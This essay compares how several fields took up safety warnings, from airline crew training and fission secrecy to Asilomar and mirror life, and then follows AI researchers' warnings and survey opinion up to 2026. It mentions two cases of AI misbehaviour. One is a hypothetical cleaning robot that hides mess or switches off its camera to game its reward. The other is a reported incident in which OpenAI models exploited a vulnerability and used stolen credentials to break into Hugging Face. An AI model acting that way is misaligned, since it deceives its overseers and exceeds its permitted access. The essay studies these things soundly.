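The surgical checklist partly serves to get silent colleagues to speak. Airlines began to address the same problem in the late 1970s, on the advice of psychologists, and some pilots resented it. Physicists, biologists and chemists have also argued over warnings about their own work. The useful questions in each case are who gave the advice, who resisted it and why, who vouched for it, what else was changing, and what people eventually did.

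### Teaching captains to listen

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear malfunctioned. The crew circled for about an hour while they looked into the fault and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. After about 38 minutes, the flight engineer said that another fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel". Nobody worked out how long the fuel would last. The plane ran out and crashed about six miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people aboard. The captain had far more flying experience than the other two in the cockpit, and *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, a case history by the FAA, America's aviation regulator, suggests that this may have made them less likely to question him.

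The advice that followed came from accident investigators and psychologists. According to Professional Pilot, a trade magazine, the aviation psychologist Alan Diehl helped investigate the crash for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In 1979 the NTSB asked the FAA to urge airlines to teach captains "participative management" and to train other crew members to be assertive. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, trace the training to a NASA workshop that year. Researchers there reported that the human errors behind most crashes were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. The training, first called cockpit resource management and later crew resource management, teaches crews to share information and junior members to challenge the captain.

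The crash clearly helped, but earlier ones had not been enough. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines crew became so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that they flew into the Florida Everglades, killing 101 people. United itself had accidents in December 1972 and December 1977. By 1979 psychologists could offer a diagnosis and the beginnings of a remedy, which may be why this crash had more effect than United's earlier two.

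United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. It hired management consultants and based the course on a theory of leadership by the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton, but it kept outsiders out of the classroom. In the talk *Integrated Approach to Flight Crew Training at United Airlines*, Carroll, a retired United captain, explains that pilots "become very resistant" when someone tries to get inside their heads. So United included the pilots' union in every working group and committee, and its senior vice-president of flight operations attended the first class. Each seminar had two leaders, one from management and one an ordinary line pilot. More than 100 line pilots volunteered to lead seminars.

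This fits Rogers's idea that people take advice most readily from someone like themselves. None of the line pilots needed to be eminent. In a year and a half, 4,586 people went through the training. But United made attendance compulsory, and the vice-president was there as a boss as well as a colleague, so its success doesn't show that sponsors could have succeeded without a rule.

Some pilots still called such courses "charm school" and accused the airlines of trying to manipulate their personalities. The criticism was partly fair, because the early courses, Helmreich and colleagues write, relied heavily on psychological testing and never clearly defined how to behave in a cockpit. One popular exercise asked pilots which supplies they would need to survive on the Moon. Later courses, such as Delta's, covered briefings, decisions and ways to interrupt a chain of errors. Pilots liked these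 better, though they kept complaining about "psycho-babble". Their resistance probably improved the advice, because it pushed the psychologists to say what a pilot should do.

United also wanted to film crews in the simulator. Pilots already disliked cockpit voice recorders, and Carroll says the airline "had hell" getting them to accept the camera. United won them over by letting each crew discuss its own tape, which was then erased. Carroll thought that by 1983 it would have been just as hard to take the tapes away.

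The training's effect on safety is harder to determine. Carroll and Taggart report in *Cockpit Resource Management* that 84% of participants arrived believing their own style was about as effective as possible, and fewer than 30% still believed it at the end. Carroll also says that United's failure rate fell by two thirds, and credits the training. But United had meanwhile switched from bringing pilots in twice a year to once a year. Carroll and Taggart also worked for a joint venture that sold the course to other airlines.

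Helmreich and colleagues had less reason to promote the training and were more careful in their claims. They argue that crashes are so rare that nobody will ever measure the training's effect on the accident rate. Observers on ordinary flights did see crews behave differently when their training included simulator practice and regular refreshers. But pilots' support for the basic ideas declined over the years, and every airline had a few pilots, called "cowboys" by their colleagues, who rejected them outright.

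In 1990 the FAA offered airlines more freedom to design their own training if they included crew resource management. By the mid-1990s the FAA had made this training compulsory, according to John in *Lessons from 1978 Portland plane crash are still saving lives today*. Many big airlines had adopted it years earlier, so the rule probably mainly affected airlines that had not.

### Keeping fission secret

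Leo Szilard was a physicist, so he was less of an outsider than a philosopher would be. But when he asked other physicists in 1939 to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, he had no job or home. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the participants' papers and interviews, shows how much this mattered.

Szilard had worried since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind at the time. They also suspected him of taking out patents to make money, and they found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

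By January 1939 physicists knew that uranium atoms could split, and Szilard, now in New York, approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

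On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team he rightly guessed was working on fission. He said steps might be needed to stop publication, and he would cable if anyone agreed on them. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on uranium but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going.

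The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. As they finished their papers, German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers back. Szilard's friends then recruited other laboratories. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep it secret.

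Joliot refused to join the pact, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team also feared that rivals would overtake them and make it harder to raise money for nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep a pact promoted, so far as they knew, by "two Central European refugees". They had also read a misleading press report suggesting that the important facts were already public in America. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

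That is a guess, and a letter from Bohr would have left most of Joliot's other reasons unchanged. Advice to keep a discovery secret is also unusually demanding, because one refusal can ruin the secrecy. Suppose ten laboratories could each make the discovery, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping the pact. The chance that all ten keep it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If a trusted sponsor raised each laboratory's chance to 98%, the chance for all ten would be about 82%. A sponsor with a small influence on each laboratory can therefore make a pact much more likely to hold, but would have to reach every laboratory.

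In April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Szilard then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign because, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard. The letter led to an official committee on uranium, but the committee did almost nothing about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

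They did so that summer. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had changed his mind after long conversations with Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner. He had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he used a seat on one of its bodies to set up a committee that would read papers on fission before journals printed them. He told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

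Breit was clearly a sponsor, but the war was also changing minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, and that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Weart dates Breit's move to around the beginning of June, when France was collapsing. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, puts the proposal in April, before Germany attacked France. If the April date is right, the fall of France did not prompt the proposal, though it may well explain why editors accepted it.

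Fermi had withheld an important measurement before Breit's committee existed. He had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. When Szilard asked him not to publish this, Fermi lost his temper. He complied only after George Pegram, a respected older colleague at Columbia, made the same request, and he did so without changing his principles. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and abandoned it for a much scarcer material, which they never had enough of.

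### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1974, eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that adding a gene for a toxin, for example, might make a harmless microbe dangerous. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) recalls widespread consternation among scientists, some of whom doubted there was any risk. But he says everyone observed the moratorium.

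In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide what to do next. Most were American scientists, and 16 were journalists, according to Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*. They concluded that the research should resume under strict guidelines, though some of the most notable participants objected. The guidelines set four levels of containment, from minimal to high, depending on the experiment's risk. America's National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued official guidelines in 1976.

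Biologists had therefore given up promising experiments before any accident or law, which is strong evidence against the view that only an accident or a law can make a field change. They did have a political motive. Berg writes that the participants had a stake in "not leaving the rules for conducting the research to be set by others". But we can learn little from the letter about outside recommendations, because the people who gave and sponsored the advice were among those who would have to follow it.

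The organisers also chose the agenda. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that they explicitly excluded ethics and biosecurity, and that the meeting did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, such as crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that this kind of self-regulation can protect scientists' autonomy in the short run but has bred distrust.

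Berg replies that those questions were still far off, and that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on whether the experiments people were already planning would make anyone ill. This is a fair defence of the agenda for February 1975, but a weaker one of the meeting as a model, because the people who set the agenda were the ones who most wanted the research to continue. The critics see the later fight over modified crops as a reopening of what Asilomar had left out, but many of the farmers and shoppers who objected to the crops would surely have done so whatever biologists had discussed in 1975.

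Berg also says that the scientists who saw no danger turned out to be right. In thirty years researchers carried out hundreds of millions of these experiments, and nobody documented a hazard to public health. The moratorium was still reasonable, because hardly anyone had data at the time. But it shows that respected insiders can get a field to take a precaution whether or not the danger is real.

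### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes their warning of "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species".

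The group included two Nobel laureates and experts from various disciplines. More tellingly, The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some members had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it. The group believed that nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

Other institutions responded quickly. The news site ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not pay for work aimed at mirror organisms. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization explained in February 2026 why mirror life could plausibly be catastrophic. BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded a month later that the ability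 to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the parts.

Some of these responses were not independent of the original warning. The scientists who gave the warning have worked through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies in America to hold a workshop on the subject. By Goldman's reasoning, that workshop is weaker evidence of spreading concern than one that somebody else had proposed.

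The advice on mirror life has not become a requirement either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger action by governments. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urged American policymakers to start on laws and treaties now because they take a long time. The synthetic biologist John Glass has also called for a legal ban, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*.

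Mirror-life researchers gave up a long-term goal before any accident or law. This is another counterexample to the strict view that fields accept limits only after one or the other, but these researchers had little to lose. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says that nobody can yet make a mirror organism, and that some scientists think it is more than ten years away. Researchers can still make mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Few careers and no company's products depended on a mirror bacterium. The advice against making one will be harder to follow if the last safe step towards it proves profitable.

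### Drexler and Smalley

In nanotechnology, an outsider raised a similar worry, but the field's most prominent scientist opposed him. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, predicted "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He warned that some might copy themselves out of control. If each machine built a copy of itself every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become 2^36, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. People called the result "grey goo".

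Drexler wanted precautions in place before anyone could build such machines. In 1999 the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, held a workshop that drafted voluntary guidelines. One principle was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, told Drexler that *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. But in *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work. He said a machine would need to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and its fingers would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. He also said the atoms would stick to the fingers.

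Drexler and Smalley argued in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the ribosomes in every living cell build proteins without them. Smalley replied that ribosomes work in water, where nobody could make most of the materials Drexler had in mind. He also said that Drexler and those around him had "scared our children".

Smalley had campaigned for federal money for nanotechnology, and a public panic about grey goo could have threatened it. But his objection was about chemistry, and he was one of the world's best chemists. Drexler had a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology but was not known for laboratory chemistry, so by Ballantyne's standard he needed to show that his skills applied there. His best-known supporter, Marvin Minsky, wrote the foreword to his book, but Minsky was a founder of AI, so his name carried less weight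 with chemists.

Nanotechnologists did take up another safety problem, which was whether ordinary nanoparticles are toxic. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended more research on this question and tighter control of nanoparticles in the meantime. Chemists could start the research at once with materials they already had. The same year Drexler himself wrote, with Chris Phoenix, that molecular manufacturing would not need self-replicating machines and that nobody was likely to build a runaway one by accident.

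Smalley probably made it harder for a young chemist to take Drexler seriously. It is less clear that he changed what the field did about safety, because there were no assemblers to regulate. But mirror bacteria don't exist either, and funders acted on the warning about them within about a year. One difference is that people who had wanted to build mirror life vouched for the danger. Another is that natural bacteria already copy themselves, so nobody had to be convinced that a mirror version could. Chemists, however, had reason to doubt that an assembler could exist. With only two cases, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

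### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who gave the advice | Main resistance | Who vouched for it | What else was changing | What people adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew training | Investigators and psychologists | Pilots who disliked the psychology | Managers, the union, line pilots | Repeated crashes | Training from 1981, later compulsory |
| Fission secrecy | Szilard, a marginal physicist | Fermi and Joliot, over openness, credit and doubts about a bomb | Breit, in 1940 | War | Nothing lasting in 1939, censorship in 1940 |
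| Recombinant DNA | Leading biologists | Colleagues who saw little risk | The same biologists | Public alarm, threat of laws | A pause in 1974, guidelines in 1976 |
| Mirror life | Scientists from several fields | Little so far, since few would lose by it | Nobel laureates, former mirror-life researchers | Progress on mirror molecules | Refusals by some funders, no ban |
| Assemblers | Drexler, an engineer | Smalley, on chemistry and public fear | Minsky, from AI | New federal funding | Voluntary guidelines with little effect |

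In every case where a field changed its practice, respected insiders had backed the advice. Other pressures usually favoured the change too, as the insurance crisis did when anaesthetists took up monitoring. The successful advice also tended to leave people with most of what they wanted. Biologists could resume their experiments, physicists who withheld papers under Breit's scheme could expect to keep the credit, and airline captains stayed in command. Joliot refused secrecy when he thought it would lose him both the discovery and the money to pursue it.

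But these cases are famous, and fame can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose that 100 outside recommendations have an eminent sponsor and 1,000 do not, and that fields adopt 10% of each, so sponsors make no difference. That gives 10 sponsored successes and 100 unsponsored ones. Suppose also that historians cover half of the sponsored successes, because eminent scientists make good stories, and 2% of the others. A reader would find five successes with a sponsor and two without, and would naturally conclude that sponsors are very important.

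Failures are even easier to miss. If a safety engineer sent an airline a good idea in 1965 and nobody answered, there is probably no book about it. People also remember warnings that came true better than those that didn't, so famous cases make resistance look more foolish than it usually is. The five cases in the table can disprove a claim that something always or never happens, but they can't show how often outside advice succeeds or how much a sponsor improves its chances.

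Estimating that would require a list of recommendations drawn up before anyone knew their outcomes. Aviation has such a list in the NTSB's numbered recommendations, which include A-79-47, its request about assertive crews. A researcher could take every recommendation from 1979, most of which would be little-known ones about parts such as bolts and fuel gauges. The researcher could then record which ones a respected pilot or airline publicly backed in the first year, and check which ones airlines had adopted by 1989. Sponsors may choose advice that would have succeeded anyway, so the researcher would also need to compare recommendations of similar cost.

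## Senior AI researchers who warned, 2013 to 2026

AI researchers, unlike researchers in those other fields, answered nearly the same survey questions about safety several times from 2016 to 2023. During those years, some of the field's most respected people took up warnings that had mostly come from outsiders. If sponsors change researchers' views, the survey answers should have shifted after these people spoke.

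### Russell and the deep-learning researchers

Russell spoke about the danger of advanced AI on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013. In April 2014 he published an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Later that year he warned that an advanced AI might carry out people's instructions to the letter and still produce a result they did not want.

This did little to help Russell persuade the people building deep learning. Krueger recalled in 2026 that they dismissed Russell as belonging to an older school of AI and looked up to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who all played down the danger. Krueger is describing his own corner of the field more than ten years later, and he now campaigns on the issue, so researchers elsewhere may have been more receptive. But if he is right, Russell had the least influence in the part of the field whose methods were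 about to become dominant.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who had been warning about AI, including Bostrom. Thousands of people signed the open letter that followed, which called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and came with a list of suggested topics. Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research, and the institute used part of it to fund 37 projects that year.

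Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed. Hinton and Bengio later warned of extinction, while LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction, but all three could accept the text because it did not mention extinction or call for anyone to stop anything. The grants may have had more effect than the signatures, because a student with funding could spend years on a question that a supervisor considered speculative.

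In June 2016 six researchers, three of them at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover up the mess or switch off its camera. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or clean a factory using methods that were safe only in the office where it was trained. It also has to learn what its owner wants without asking about every object on the floor.

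The robot that hides the mess and Bostrom's superintelligence both pursue what their instructions reward instead of what people wanted, but a graduate student could study the robot's version of this flaw on a laptop.

None of the six authors had anything like Russell's standing in 2016. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano were still doctoral students, and Dario Amodei did not co-found Anthropic until 2021. The paper's success therefore suggests that competent translators can achieve much of what a sponsor can. But having Google's name on the paper helped, and Russell and the open letter had already made the subject more respectable.

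The respect was fairly shallow. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and tell him about their own research.

### What researchers thought before ChatGPT

In a 2016 survey published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 47% of researchers said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did at the time (35% answered "more" and 12% "much more"). Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers a similar question in autumn 2019, and 68% wanted safety to have more priority (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

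Zhang and colleagues warn that some of the 21-point rise in three years may be due to their change in the definition of safety, so the people who had been speaking out may not deserve credit for all of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports two later surveys that went back to the 2016 definition.

| When researchers answered | Wanted more priority for safety | What "safety" meant |
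|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 47% | Research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, not at improving its capabilities |
| September and October 2019 | 68% | Making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operators intend |
| 2022 | Slightly under 70% | As in 2016 |
| Autumn 2023 | 70% | As in 2016, with an extra example about bias for some respondents |

The 2019 definition is hard to object to, since almost any engineer would like systems to be more robust. The 2016 definition listed examples that included long-term existential risks, which might have put some people off. But the new wording probably didn't produce the whole increase, because the figure didn't drop when the old wording returned. The wording could still have affected when the rise seemed to happen. Perhaps only 55% would have wanted more priority in 2019 under the old definition, with the rest of the increase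 coming later.

Either way, nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT. The 2022 survey took place about fourteen months before the one in autumn 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. So neither the release nor Hinton's and Bengio's later warnings can explain the rise.

Russell and *Concrete Problems* are plausible causes because both were prominent during those years. But AI was also improving quickly. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and by 2020 language models could write passable essays. Ordinary harms were in the news too. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and researchers were finding racial bias in software that courts and police used.

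Some of the answers to Zhang and colleagues' survey suggest that many researchers who wanted more work on safety in 2019 had these ordinary harms in mind. The five issues they considered most important for companies and governments to manage were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy, and mass surveillance. The researchers rated "value alignment", the issue closest to Russell's concern, as less important than the American public did.

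In the 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers read a version of Russell's argument and then answered questions about the problem it described. The share who thought this problem was harder than other problems in AI rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in 2023. In 2023, 54% also called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. These answers are consistent with Russell's argument having gained support.

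Far fewer researchers, only about 8% in 2016, thought it more valuable to work on Russell's problem than on other problems in AI. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in 2023 still did not generally think so. A person can consistently believe that a problem is important and hard, but that someone else should work on it first or that it is too early to make progress. The strangers at Krueger's conferences seemed to believe roughly this.

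The surveys do not show how many individual researchers changed their minds, because the field was growing so fast. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less. Suppose two thirds of the 2022 respondents had joined the field since 2016, and the other third still answered as researchers had in 2016. More than 80% of the newcomers would then have to want more priority for safety for the total to reach 70%. That is high but not absurd, since the field already had safety workshops when they joined. Zhang and colleagues' sample included people who had also answered in 2016, so comparing those people's two sets of answers would help to show how much of the change came from researchers changing their minds and how much from new people joining.

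If newcomers account for most of the change, Russell may have influenced the field mainly through people who had not yet entered it. Many students learned AI from his textbook, and a student choosing a topic has less to give up than a professor with a laboratory.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories, in an open letter, to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Russell signed the letter, but no leading company paused. In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He said he had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to become more intelligent than people, and no longer thought it would take that long.

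Both men gave the progress of AI as a reason for changing their minds, and neither said that a respected colleague had persuaded them. They had surely heard Russell's argument long before, and they had signed the 2015 letter. So a few months with the new language models alarmed two of the field's leaders after a sponsor's advocacy had failed to. This is some evidence that advances in AI's capabilities persuade researchers more than a respected sponsor does, at least those at the top of a field, who have fewer colleagues to look up to.

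The earlier advocacy may still have mattered. Progress in AI frightens people only if they have a reason to think a more capable machine would be dangerous, and LeCun, for example, saw the same models and was not alarmed. Bostrom and Russell had supplied such a reason.

The one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by Hinton and Bengio, came out about four weeks after people learned that Hinton had left Google. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it at its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists highly respected sponsors, including the two most-cited computer scientists, researchers who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and scientists behind AlphaGo and every version of GPT. Meta's leaders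 had not signed.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Its organisers were trying to make this easier, as a sponsor does for a nervous junior colleague. The statement was also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns, so that each would know the others knew. This could work even if it changed nobody's opinion, because a student who had already been worrying privately could now cite Hinton.

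### What the new sponsors did to opinion

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers that autumn, a few months after the statement, and asked some of the same questions as in 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% |
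| The same, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Chance that people's inability to control AI causes it, median | 10% | 10% |
| The same, mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |

Researchers now expected machines to outperform people at everything thirteen years sooner than they had previously estimated, but they thought extinction no more likely. They had apparently changed their minds about how fast AI was improving, which they could see for themselves, but not about how dangerous it would be, even though Hinton and Bengio had recently publicly supported warnings about the danger.

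Only 149 people answered the first extinction question in 2022, so the comparison is imprecise. The change in the mean could be anything from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about four, which is consistent with the statement having a small effect but not a dramatic one. On a separate question that many more people answered, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 48% to 38%.

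The survey may also be poor at detecting changes in opinion. Someone who has rarely thought about extinction and feels that it is unlikely but possible may write 5% whatever the news. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had given the effects of very advanced AI little or no thought had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, offers this as evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the results by responding more often. The finding is good evidence for that, but it also suggests that many people gave a rough guess, which a statement by Hinton would not necessarily change.

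The question about priorities has a different weakness. Respondents said whether society should prioritise safety research more than it currently does, and by late 2023 governments and companies were giving safety more attention. Someone who wanted $100 million spent on it in 2022, when society was spending $50 million, would answer "more". If spending then doubled and they now wanted $200 million, they would still answer "more". Respondents may therefore have wanted more safety work than before, even though the share answering "more" stayed at 70%.

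Researchers were much less keen on the most demanding advice. Half a year after Bengio and Russell called for a pause, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one and 38% a faster one. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing a race cannot explain why so few wanted to slow down. Most had not accepted the advice to do so. More than half also said people's concerns about AI's future risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

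So the surveys support a modest view of sponsors. Agreement that safety deserves more attention grew while Russell and *Concrete Problems* were making the case, and did not change when more famous people made a more alarming case. A supporter of the strict view could say that the field needed a sponsor only once and already had one by 2023, but that would mean the statement on extinction was largely unnecessary for persuading AI researchers, whatever its effect on politicians.

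More recent figures do not help much. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Most of the sceptics in the institute's 2023 debate were superforecasters, but that debate was about existential catastrophe, which is very different from an event that kills 50 people. The panel also answered before the Hugging Face incident, so its forecasts cannot show how researchers reacted to that summer's events.

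### From warnings to recommendations

After the statement, the field's leading figures began asking for specific measures. Twenty-five experts, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, published a paper in *Science* in May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were among its best-known authors, so some of the advice came from outside the field, with leading AI researchers as co-authors.

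According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the paper recommended that governments fund expert oversight bodies, require rigorous risk assessments and make companies show that their systems could not cause harm, for example through safety cases. Rules would tighten automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability and relax if progress slowed. Governments would also need to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Russell complained that there were more regulations on sandwich shops than on AI companies. America's AI Safety Institute then had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration.

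The paper also estimated that only 1% to 3% of publications on AI concerned safety. A few months earlier, 70% of researchers had said that society should give safety research more priority. The two figures measure different things, but they show how much researchers' opinions and their work can differ when no one has to act on an opinion. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, thought companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

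Bengio was also chairing the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned after the Bletchley summit of November 2023. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work, but by design it recommends no policies. That probably made it easier for thirty governments to nominate advisers to it, and for experts who disagree to work on it together. It gives officials who have never read Bostrom a respectable document to cite, but without recommendations it can also be cited by officials who want to do nothing.

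In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely, and strong public support. CyberScoop reports that the other signatories included Steve Bannon, who had worked for President Trump, Susan Rice, who had worked for President Obama, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The list shows that people in both parties share the worry, but it probably carries less weight with engineers, who have no reason to think that an actor has checked the argument. The leading companies kept trying to build more capable systems.

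### Coxon and the colleagues who backed him

By the summer of 2026, AI companies' staff knew about the danger without outsiders having to tell them. After the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,300 employees signed the July letter asking for a way to slow automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), two of OpenAI's models had found an unknown vulnerability that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems.

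Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the signers he had talked to wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause. This was much less than the March 2023 letter had asked for. On 28 August, a month after the employees' letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings over the years. Coxon was no more eminent than they were. He said that staff at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while those at Anthropic understood the risks but were locked in a race.

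This time two senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported much of the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction and kept building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

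Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the 2022 survey, in which the typical researcher gave a 10% chance that losing control over AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The numbers are close, but the survey's question had no deadline. A researcher could answer 10% while thinking of the next two centuries, so Hubinger's claim was considerably more alarming.

Other people who had worked on safety soon joined in. Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Joe Benton, who had managed a safety team at Anthropic, asked for more transparency and independent safeguards (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence*).

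These researchers are respected but not ideal sponsors. They had all chosen to work on AI safety, presumably because they already thought AI might be dangerous, and Chivers describes Christiano as a longstanding believer. An outsider therefore learns little from hearing that they are worried. But they did reveal that the danger seemed closer to them than before, and that people inside a company were willing to say so while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Hubinger and Marks had something to lose by agreeing with a man who had just accused their employer of acting irresponsibly.

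Marks also wrote, from impression rather than a survey, that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, the pattern is the reverse of what Hobbhahn found among academics, and of what we would expect if senior people defend their life's work. A company like Anthropic was founded by people who worried about AI, and its leaders may prefer to promote others who do. Senior staff also know more about unreleased models. Any of these could explain the pattern.

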